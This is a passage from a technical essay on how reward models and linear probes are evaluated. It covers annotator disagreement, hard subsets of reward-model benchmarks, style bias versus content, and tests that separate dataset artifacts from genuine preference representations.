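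On the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, average accuracy fell from 79.6% with two classes to 67.0% with three. (The paper's text gives 64.5%, but the six scores in its table average 67.0%.) Accuracy on correctness fell from 72.6% to 51.5%, while accuracy on harmlessness fell only from 90.9% to 87.3%. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models find subtle preferences harder to capture. They suggest that accuracy on harmlessness fell less because many reward models already represent it well, even at a subtle level.

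Part of the fall comes from the number of classes, since random guessing is right half the time with two classes and a third of the time with three. We can correct for this with (a − g) / (1 − g), where a is the accuracy and g is the accuracy of guessing. This gives 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. On this scale, the average falls from 59% to 50%, correctness falls from 45% to 27%, and harmlessness barely changes, from 82% to 81%.

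The correction gives a strange result for helpfulness, which rises from 42% to 58%. Splitting one of two classes cannot make a task easier, because anyone who can tell all three classes apart can also tell the original two apart. The likely cause is that the classes differ in size. If so, always choosing the most common class beats random guessing, and one half and one third are the wrong values for g.

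Huo and colleagues list class sizes for the training data. Several reward models' scores suggest the class sizes in the test data. Three of these models score exactly 74.5% on two-class correctness, and 82.2% recurs for verbosity, most plausibly because their classifiers chose the same class every time. The table compares GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B with the constant guesses inferred from these repeated scores.

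| Quality | Two classes | Constant guess | Three classes | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 54.5% | 87.3% | 46–54% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 74.5% | 51.5% | about 47% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 72.6% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 90.9% | 59.6% | about 53% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 82.2% | 63.0% | 62.1% |

With two classes, the reward model clearly beats a constant guess only on harmlessness. On correctness, it is slightly below the constant guess with two classes and slightly above it with three. From two classes to three, accuracy on correctness falls by about 27 points for the constant guess and 21 points for the reward model, so the reward model's fall is not evidence that fine distinctions are harder for it.

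A classifier can score below the constant guess even if the activations contain the information. About 60% of the training responses for correctness are labeled "correct", compared with apparently 74.5% of the test responses. A classifier trained on that mix may label too many test responses incorrect and lose accuracy, even if it detects real differences. Calculating accuracy separately for each class and averaging the two would correct for this.

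There is also some evidence that the scores track how useful a reward model is for training. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and used each to train a language model. For every quality, the reward models' three-class scores correlated at more than 0.8 with the language models' performance. Some of this correlation could be because more data improved both results.

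Even with its steady score on harmlessness, the reward model may not recognise minor harm. Minor harm is the middle class and makes up only about 8% of the three-class training data. If its share of the test data is similar, a classifier that never predicts minor harm but gets 95% of the other responses right would score about 88%. Accuracy on the middle class alone would be more informative than overall accuracy.

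### Difficult pairs and divided opinions

As with HH-RLHF, low accuracy on narrow-margin pairs could be a limit of the labels rather than of the probe.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined a dataset in which people chose between two summaries of the same text. They report that the researchers who collected the dataset agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a human writer. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two summaries.

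These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy gap label errors could explain. If annotators agree on 65% of the narrow-margin pairs in the opening example, then by the reasoning used earlier for HH-RLHF, between 23% and 35% of the labels are wrong or arbitrary. If these errors are independent of the probe's own, its 55% accuracy would rise to 59–67% against correct labels. The probe scored 95% on wide margins, so label errors would account for about 4 to 12 of the 40 points between the bins, and the rest would be a real weakness on close pairs. Label errors could explain more of the gap if agreement were lower or if the errors were concentrated on the pairs that the probe finds hard.

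How a researcher should handle disagreement depends on its cause. Annotators may share a standard but make mistakes, in which case better labels exist and more effort will find them. They may also want different things, and then no single label is correct. In the summarisation data, agreement rose to about 95% once the researchers discussed their choices, which is evidence of mistakes. Some of them may have given way to colleagues, but a rise that large suggests they had missed things on first reading.

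For open-ended requests, differences in taste seem to matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They then read samples of these disagreements and recorded one or more apparent causes for each. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other on these causes. Still, when annotators disagree about length, a probe's "wrong" choice is not necessarily a mistake about quality.

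Repeated annotation can help separate mistakes from differences in taste. If annotators shared a standard and each chose the better response 77% of the time, two of them would agree about 65% of the time. The majority would become more reliable as more annotators were added.

| Annotators per pair | Majority picks the better response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 9 | 97% |

If the population is evenly divided, no number of annotators will produce a stable majority. With many votes, an evenly divided population is easy to tell apart from one that mostly prefers one summary. One comparison in the summarisation dataset received 22 votes, which split 11 to 11. If each vote had a 77% chance of going to the better summary, an even split would occur about 0.3% of the time. Four votes are much less informative, since at the same 77% chance they would split 2 to 2 about 18% of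 the time.

An even split among annotators can mean that the two responses are equally good, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Recording how strongly each annotator states their preference, as well as how much annotators agree, distinguishes these cases.

| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences | Easy pair with a reliable label | Strong tastes that conflict |
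| Slight preferences | Close pair with a reliable label | Nearly equal responses |

The close pairs with reliable labels are the ones to use for measuring difficulty. If a probe scores 95% on easy pairs and 55% on these, label errors are unlikely to explain the gap. MultiPref records both strength of preference and agreement between annotators, but with only four votes per pair, some of the agreement on close pairs will be due to chance. In 11% of its pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. A measure based only on agreement would group these pairs with near-ties.

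Discarding every pair on which annotators disagree is a simpler remedy, but it can change what a model learns. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, choosing pairs with high agreement, low agreement, a range of agreement levels, or at random. The model trained on a range was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on low agreement learned the slowest. They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries. After training on high-agreement pairs, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.51 with relevance. After training on a range, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.74. Some of this difference may be chance, since there was only one reward model per condition, but it suggests that a preference direction learned from high-agreement pairs could represent a different mixture of qualities from one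 learned on the full range.

Pairs with verifiable answers do not need a vote to decide the label. For example, a researcher could pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with one that contains a subtle slip and ends in the wrong number. A checker would supply the label, and the researcher would measure difficulty by how often people spot the slip in a limited time. If a probe scores 55% on the pairs that most people get wrong, disagreement over the labels cannot explain the result, because the labels do not depend on opinion. However, this method tests only correctness, not preferences about tone, level of detail or which of two reasonable readings of a request to answer.

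## What hard subsets of reward-model benchmarks show

Several reward-model benchmarks have both easy and hard subsets, which lets readers compare a model's scores on the two. The hard subsets are hard for different reasons. In some, the worse answer looks better than the good one. In others, the worse answer's only fault is a small error, or finding its fault requires solving a difficult problem. None of these is quite the same as a small difference in quality. For example, an answer to the wrong question can be much worse than the other answer and still get the higher score.

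### Answers that look good but miss the request

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Its Chat section has 358 pairs. In 290 of them, the chosen response comes from a stronger model than the rejected one, for example GPT-4 Turbo against the much weaker Alpaca 7B. In the other 68, a language model had rated the chosen response 9 or 10 out of 10 and the rejected one 5 or lower. The Chat pairs are easy, and in most of them, knowing which model wrote each response is enough to predict the label.

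The Chat-Hard section has 456 pairs. In 37, the ratings are close (7 or 8 against 5 or 6). The other 419 come from LLMBar, a test set that *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced, and 319 of those are adversarial. For most of the adversarial pairs, the builders took a request with a good answer, found or wrote a similar request, and used an answer to the second request as the rejected response to the first. For a request about cooking pasta at altitude, the rejected response might be a polished answer about baking bread at altitude. In the largest adversarial set, a weaker model wrote the good answer and a stronger model wrote the rejected one. The more polished response is therefore likely to be the rejected one, the reverse of the Chat section, so a reward model that favors polish should do well on Chat and badly here.

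The table gives results from 2024, which are now history. Its last column pools the four adversarial sets by size.

| Model | Chat | Close ratings | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 96.9% | 86.5% | 93.0% | 70.5% |
| Starling-RM 34B | 96.9% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 42.6% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 95.8% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 51.7% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 81.6% | 59.5% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
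| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 57.3% | 67.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% |

ArmoRM and Starling have identical scores on Chat but are 28 points apart on the adversarial pairs. A reward model with no relevant information would score about 50% on those pairs. Starling's 42.6% is too far below that to be chance, so Starling must be rewarding something that the wrong answers have more of.

Close ratings hardly hurt Starling's accuracy. It scores 91.9% on these pairs, which is far above 42.6% even though there are only 37 of them and the interval is about ±9 points. Chat-Hard is hard for this model because of misleading appearances rather than closeness in quality between the two answers. A researcher who used Chat-Hard as a sample of narrow-margin pairs would misread the result.

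Whether the adversarial pairs are harder than Chat depends on the model. Qwen1.5 did better on the adversarial pairs than on Chat, where it was only slightly above chance. The smaller and larger Qwen1.5 models that Lambert and colleagues tested also scored higher on Chat-Hard than on Chat.

### Small errors and elaborate wrong answers

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate the content of an answer from its style. It shows the problem with one reward model's scores for three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and scored 4.48. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and scored 4.47. The third makes the same mistake but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66.

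GPT-4o first answered the benchmark's chat questions correctly, and a long jailbreak prompt then made it insert factual errors. Annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the benchmark includes one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed, so these errors occurred naturally. The safety questions pair a refusal with a response that complies.

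GPT-4o then rewrote every response in two plainer styles, so each response had three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
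| **Correct answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The content is meant to be the same in all nine cells. The correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one on the Easy split and less elaborate on the Hard split. A drop in accuracy from Easy to Hard therefore reflects both the reward model's sensitivity to content and its preference for length and formatting. Only the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style, measure sensitivity to content separately.

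A small extension of the earlier formula for probe accuracy can roughly separate the two effects. Suppose correctness raises a response's score by an average of c relative to the noise, and the more elaborate style raises it by t. Accuracy is then Φ(c + t) on Easy, Φ(c) on Normal and Φ(c − t) on Hard. The last two columns of the table give the values of c and t implied by the 2024 scores, with c taken from Normal and t from the distance between Easy and Hard.

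| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content, c | Style, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron Reward 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.46 | −0.16 |

Skywork had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested. A more elaborate style raised its scores about as much as being right did, so the two effects roughly cancelled on the Hard split. BTRM and Nemotron were within two points of each other when styles matched but more than 21 points apart on Hard, and style accounts for almost all of that difference. SOLAR scored plainer answers slightly higher, so the Hard split was the easiest one for it.

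The estimates are rough because each split averages over four subjects of very different difficulty and over style gaps of one and two steps. The matched cells are also imperfect. In the chat questions, the wrong answers in the two detailed styles are about 16% longer than the correct ones, though the lengths are nearly equal in mathematics and code. A concise rewrite could also omit the sentence containing the error, which would make the "wrong" answer acceptable.

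Difficulty also varied by subject. Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. The errors were natural in mathematics and code, which were harder than chat, where the errors were requested. Natural errors were also harder in RewardBench 2's factuality experiment, but mathematics and code differ from chat in many other ways too.

### Correct and incorrect answers to difficult problems

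*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) turns existing sets of difficult problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one incorrect. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 350 pairs, and each judge sees every pair in both orders so that favoring the first answer does not help. In the original tests, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models scored between 59% and 64%.

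JudgeBench has no easy part, but two papers list scores for some of the same older models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists their scores on RewardBench's Chat section, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists their scores on JudgeBench.

| Model | RewardBench Chat | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 96.9% | 53.2% |
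| InternLM2 7B Reward | 99.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 59.8% |

With 350 pairs, the confidence interval around each JudgeBench score is about ±5 points, so ArmoRM's 53.2% is consistent with guessing. The pairs are hard because a judge often has to work out the solution, or at least find the faulty step, before it can tell which answer is right. They can be hard even when the wrong answer is no more polished than the right one, and disagreement between annotators cannot explain the low scores.

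### Three wrong answers instead of one

RewardBench 2 makes the task harder partly through its format. In five of its six subject areas, including factuality, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with many valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. This area tests whether every valid answer scores above every invalid one and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the valid answers.

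Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop would occur even if the new bad responses were no better than the old ones. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the three bad responses are equally bad and independent, the format alone changes accuracy as follows.

| Accuracy against one bad response | Accuracy against three |
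|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 88% |

ArmoRM averages 90.4% over the four main sections of the first benchmark and scores 66.5% on the second. The calculation suggests that the extra competing responses account for about half of the 24-point drop. The rest would have to come from harder responses, new subjects and new prompts. About 70% of the second benchmark's prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

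Scores within the benchmark varied widely at its launch in 2025. The leading reward model, the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on Focus, whose off-topic rejected answers follow LLMBar's method, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as a ban on one letter. Several reward models had scored below chance on the Focus kind of pair in 2024, so that kind was nearly solved a year later, at least in this form. Precise instructions were still difficult, even though a few lines of code could check a constraint like the letter ban.

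A harder benchmark can rank models in much the same order as an easier one. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models in similar ways and scored them on several benchmarks. Total scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with those on the first RewardBench and at 0.96 with those on RM-Bench. The correlation between the two versions of RewardBench was weaker for reward models trained by other groups. Malik and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned those models to the first version.

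### How far the gap had closed by 2026

Scores on the hard subsets have risen a great deal since these benchmarks came out. The first three rows of the next table come from Wang, He and colleagues. The last three come from *JudgeProfile* (2026) and show general language models acting as judges. These scores are not necessarily the best of the year.

| Reward model or judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, all splits | RewardBench 2 |
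|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B (2024) | 53.2% | 67.7% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 59.8% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B (2025) | 73.4% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 62.6% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 81.5% | 94.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 83.6% | 94.4% |

The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. *JudgeProfile* probably used only part of JudgeBench. Kimi K3's 93.5% cannot be the share of all 350 pairs it judged correctly, because 327 correct answers would give 93.4% and 328 would give 93.7%. Its score and those of six other judges all fit a set of 154 pairs. On RewardBench 2, the judges' scores are comparable with the others only if the judges also chose among four responses.

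*JudgeProfile* also gives each score as a change from one value to another, and the table shows the first. Kimi K3's second value is 99.7% on RM-Bench but only 80.5% on JudgeBench, so the change does not look like a general gain in ability. Even the lower figure for JudgeBench is far above GPT-4o's.

The same judges agree with only 77% to 80% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which wasn't designed to be hard. Kimi K3 therefore agrees with more of the labels in the "hard" benchmark than in UltraFeedback. One likely reason is that labels based on correct answers are more reliable than labels based on GPT-4's scores for overall quality.

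The gap between Chat and Chat-Hard scores has narrowed but not disappeared. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, released in 2024, scores 95.8% on Chat and 91.4% on Chat-Hard, but only 54.7% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions and 53.2% on its code questions. Being able to disregard misleading surface features evidently did not enable the model to find small errors.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model that writes out its criteria and compares the responses on each one before it decides. It scores 92.7% on Chat and 84.8% on Chat-Hard, a gap of 8 points. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.4% and 82.6% for a similar model that first lists the differences between the responses. GPT-4o has a gap of 20 points, but it scores 96.1% on Chat, so part of the narrowing comes from lower scores on the easy pairs, which the gap alone doesn't show.

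A fairly standard reward model can do worse than guessing on RM-Bench's Hard split. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained one from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset and got 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's errors on each split and trained again on the same pairs with new weights. Accuracy fell to 73.6% on Easy and 69.1% on Normal, and rose to 56.6% on Hard.

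In the model of content and style used above, the style effect t fell from 0.67 to 0.23, while the content effect c hardly changed (0.54 to 0.50). The 14-point gain on Hard came from the smaller style effect, not from recognising more errors. The researchers chose the weights partly by using losses on RM-Bench itself, so the gain may be smaller on other data. On RewardBench 2, which they used as a check, the score fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

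### Who decides which pairs are hard

A subset labeled "hard" may not be difficult. The hard subset of *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, contains low-severity errors, but it lowered scores by only 1.5 points on average. A minor error, such as a typo, can be easy to spot.

*Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge the actions of AI agents, instead used small models to select hard pairs, and those pairs were also hard for other models. This suggests that the difficulty did not come merely from quirks of the models that selected the pairs. However, the method defines "hard" as what models get wrong. Models often learn from similar text and may share a bias toward polished prose, so a subset chosen this way may contain many pairs with misleading surface features and few that people would find close.

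Using models to select hard pairs can also exaggerate the drop in accuracy, because it is circular in the same way as taking margins from the model under test. If a builder keeps only the pairs that one reward model got wrong, that model scores 0% on the subset by construction. Some of the selected pairs will also have wrong labels, so a good judge will be marked wrong on them for preferring the better response.

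### From scores to representations

All of these benchmarks record which response gets the higher score, and none examines activations. If a reward model's output layer (the reward head) is linear, low accuracy shows only that one weight vector w performs poorly. Another direction in the same activations may do much better.

RM-Bench shows this without a probe. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's first reward model scored 42.4% on the Hard split, but it ranked 70.6% of the pairs with matched styles correctly. Its activations must therefore carry at least that much information about which answer is right, so the 42.4% is not evidence that the model fails to represent correctness. Another direction that kept the content effect and ignored style, without adding noise, would score about 71% on all three splits.

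The same paper quotes more direct evidence from SteerRM, which uses a sparse autoencoder to reduce style bias in a trained reward model without further training. On a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the Hard score rose by 10.3 points, the Easy score fell by 5.5 and the Normal score changed by only 0.2. Evidently, the model already had much of the information needed for the Hard split, but its preference for elaborate answers outweighed it. The retraining experiment supports the same conclusion less strongly, because retraining may have changed the activations as well as the head.

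Prompting can have a similar effect on judges that answer in words. The best prompting strategy in the 2023 LLMBar paper improved GPT-4's results on the benchmark's adversarial pairs by 10%.

Some low scores probably reflect missing information. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's mathematics score depends mainly on the language model it starts from. Reward models built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored up to 71.6%, slightly more than one built on a Llama model ten times the size (69.9%). The benchmark has only 183 mathematics prompts, so small differences like this one mean little. No choice of preference data had a consistent effect on mathematics scores, but Focus scores rose sharply when only the training data changed. A low mathematics score is therefore more likely to mean that the model cannot solve the problem, while a low Focus score is more likely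 to result from training.

The experiment by Wang, He and colleagues comes closest to testing a probe on a hard subset. They removed the head from an existing reward model, FsfairX, froze the rest, and trained a new, nonlinear head on the activation at the last token. On JudgeBench, FsfairX scored 56.6% with its original head, 57.1% with a new head trained on preference pairs, and 58.6% with a new head trained on the data used for ArmoRM. ArmoRM itself scored 53.2%. By their account, it also has the same frozen backbone as the 58.6% version, so only the head differs.

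If the backbones are indeed identical, the four heads produced different scores from the same activations, so the choice of head and its training data can matter. But the differences are small for a set of 350 pairs, and the order changes on RM-Bench, where the original head scores highest of the four at 71.7%. Liu, Yao and colleagues measured 67.0% for the same model in 2024, so the testing procedure can affect the score as much as the choice of head does.

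None of the four heads reached 60% on JudgeBench. The last-token activation may hold little information about which answer to a difficult question is correct, or the heads may not have learned to use it. All four were trained on general preference data, in which style and correctness often go together, and none on pairs of equally plausible answers. FsfairX was also trained on preferences before the researchers froze it, which may have weakened some information that the original language model had. Training a linear probe on the original model's activations, using pairs labelled for correctness, would test more directly whether the information is there.

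High scores also need careful interpretation. A judge that writes out a solution before its verdict performs much more computation than a single pass over the two answers. Its success on JudgeBench shows that the model can find the right answer when it writes out a solution first, but not that the activation at the end of each answer, which a probe would have to read, already contains the result. Nor does it show how many directions such a result would occupy.

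## Tests that tell a dataset artifact from a simple representation

Researchers can use several tests to check whether a probe has found a simple representation of preference or an artifact of the dataset. Each test rules out only some explanations of a high score, so a probe that relies on an artifact can pass one test and fail another.

### Surface baselines

A surface baseline uses only crude cues from the text of the responses, such as word counts, length or formatting, and not the model's activations. The researcher trains and tests it on the same pairs as the probe. If it scores as well as the probe, crude cues are enough to rank the pairs, and the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of how the model represents quality. If the probe scores much higher, the activations contain information that the cues do not.

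A weak baseline makes this test too easy to pass. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) uses probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. Its baseline uses only essay length, average sentence length and average word length, so it has no information about spelling or vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes models on prompts from safety test sets, uses a stronger comparison. It tries four baselines, which use single words, single words plus neighbouring word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone, then compares the probe with the best of them.

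If the probe only matches the word-count baseline, it may still be using the model's representation of quality rather than the cues, since word counts can happen to suffice on the same pairs. A probe that beats the baseline could be relying on cues that word counts miss, such as a contradiction between two sentences. Replacing the word counts with another model's text embedding covers more of these cues, but the embedding may itself contain information about quality.

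Subtracting the baseline's score and treating the remainder as the model's own knowledge can also mislead. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried such a correction in a test for whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. Across random splits, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used to judge significance. Allowing for this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. For preference pairs, it is safer to report both scores, with a confidence interval for their difference on the same pairs.

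### Control tasks with random labels

A control task keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with random ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method, using part-of-speech labelling as the real task. In the control task, each distinct word received a random label and kept it wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A low value suggests memorisation, while a high value suggests that the probe needed information from the model. Popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but those on the second were substantially more selective, so the two measures favoured different layers.

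This method does not carry over directly to preference pairs, because most responses occur only once. If a researcher labels each pair by coin toss, any probe's expected score on new pairs is 50%, so selectivity is accuracy minus 50 points. Random labels are more useful on the training pairs. If a probe can fit random labels perfectly, then fitting the real labels is not evidence of structure. Any linear probe can do this with 500 pairs in 4,096 dimensions.

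A dataset artifact can pass a control task with the highest possible score, because the control task does not measure how easy the contrast is. If every chosen response and no rejected response follows the word "helpful", a probe gets 100% on the real labels and 50% on random ones. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) reports a probe for text genre that beat its control task, but also says that accuracy should be higher when the genres differ more.

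Low selectivity can be misleading too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests gave the opposite result. This happens because a representation that identifies each word also lets a probe learn random labels assigned word by word.

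*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of 25 language models, has the same issue. Probes for a word's base form (such as "walk" for "walked") were 80–100% accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute the accuracy mostly to surface correlations. This pattern would also be expected if early layers simply encode which word is present.

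*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language because it always gives "love" the same label, though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This penalises complicated probes, but a one-sided template would still score well because it allows a very short description of the labels.

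### Holding out templates, topics and sources

Testing on new templates shows whether a direction depends on the wording of the training data. The researcher trains a probe on some templates, tests it on another, and repeats this until each template has been the test set. The same procedure works for topics and for the models that wrote the responses. If accuracy falls to chance, that suggests the probe learned something specific to the training groups, while steady accuracy suggests a more general direction.

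Gilg and colleagues provide an example in their study of a model's choices between tasks. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on the remainder, and repeated the process. Predictions hardly got worse on new tasks from familiar topics, but on topics absent from training they collapsed after the first removal. The later directions depended on topic, but with a random split alone, the researchers might have concluded that many directions represent preference equally well.

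Held-out templates can still share an artifact with the training templates. In the earlier example, where the offsets have length 3 and a cosine of 0.25 between them, a new template's offset adds 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to the score of the mean-difference direction, while the preference signal adds 1. If the researcher swaps the responses so that the worse one follows the "good" instruction, the score is −1 + 2.25 = 1.25, so the direction still ranks the worse response higher. The dataset needs pairs like these, in which the cue favours the worse response, to expose the artifact.

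New response sources have the same weakness if a strong model always writes the chosen response. Removing authorship from the activations does not help then, for the same reason Sahoo and colleagues' residual test could not separate format from reasoning.

A drop in accuracy can also come from narrower margins or less reliable labels in the new group, rather than from a dataset artifact. Training a second probe on that group helps to distinguish these explanations. If the second probe does no better than the first on new pairs from the group, the original direction may not have caused the drop.

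### Training on easy pairs and testing on hard ones

A probe trained on easy pairs will usually score lower on hard ones, even if its direction is perfect. The more useful comparison is with a probe trained on hard pairs. If the first probe does worse on hard pairs than the second, it may have learned a cue from the easy pairs that is missing or unhelpful in the hard ones. If the two do equally well, a shared direction is more plausible.

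The amount of training data complicates this comparison. In the earlier model with margin m and noise s, the mean-difference direction from n pairs in D dimensions has a cosine of about

1 / √(1 + D · s² / (n · m²))

with the true direction. The table uses 4,096 dimensions, m/s = 4 for easy pairs and m/s = 0.5 for hard pairs.

| Training pairs | Cosine | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
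|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 0.89 | over 99.9% | 67.2% |
| 1,000 hard | 0.24 | 83.1% | 54.8% |
| 64,000 hard | 0.89 | over 99.9% | 67.2% |

All the pairs share one true direction, and even a perfect probe would score only 69.1% on the hard pairs. The probe trained on easy pairs scores over 99.9% on easy pairs and 67.2% on hard ones, so almost all of the drop comes from the hard pairs' smaller margin. Training on 1,000 hard pairs gives worse results than training on 1,000 easy ones, even when testing on hard pairs, because the signal in hard pairs is weaker relative to the noise. The effect may be smaller in real activations because their noise is not equal in every direction.

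In this model, training on hard pairs never works better than training on the same number of easy ones. If it does in an experiment, the two sets probably differ in more than margin. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes conflicting results on this question. One group found that easy data work almost as well as hard data on hard tests, while others found that hard data generalise better. Most of these studies used only a coarse split by difficulty.

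The reverse test, training on hard pairs and testing on easy ones, can reveal a cue that predicts the opposite label in the hard set. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the more polished response is often the wrong one. A probe trained on them could learn to penalise polish and then score below 50% on easy pairs, where the better response is usually more polished.

### What misleading features did to easy-to-hard probes

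Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this kind of transfer for truth rather than preference. They trained a linear probe on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder tasks. They also trained a probe on correct labels from each hard task to estimate the best that a linear probe could do (the "supervised ceiling"), and tested prompting, unsupervised probes and combinations of methods. The paper gives the ceiling's scores only in charts, but the text reports several of the other results.

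In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the correct solution from two offered for a school mathematics problem in the GSM8K dataset. Canavan and colleagues then added an irrelevant feature that favoured one solution at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. None of these features helped identify the correct answer, so the size of the drop depended on how prominent the feature was to the model.

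On LIAR, a set of political statements with fact-check ratings, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the easy-to-hard probe's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The same was true of every other method except ensembles built from principal components. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the probe's answers matched the comments' toxicity labels about as well as their explicitness labels, or better.

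The results were better for detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. Canavan and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scored above a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing would give 0.5. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. An unsupervised probe trained on a balanced set reached 0.75 on the smaller model, so that model's activations contained readable information that the easy-to-hard probe missed.

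These results suggest that, in preference research, a direction learned from easy pairs may follow whatever feature is most prominent in the hard ones. However, the training and test sets differed in subject and format as well as difficulty, so difficulty alone may not explain the failures.

### Transfer between datasets built by different recipes

A stricter version of this test uses a second dataset that was built differently. A researcher could train a probe on HH-RLHF and test it on UltraFeedback, which has different prompts, response-writing models and judge. If accuracy stays well above chance, an artifact of how one dataset was built is an unlikely explanation. A drop to chance suggests either an artifact or a difference in the criteria used to choose the preferred responses.

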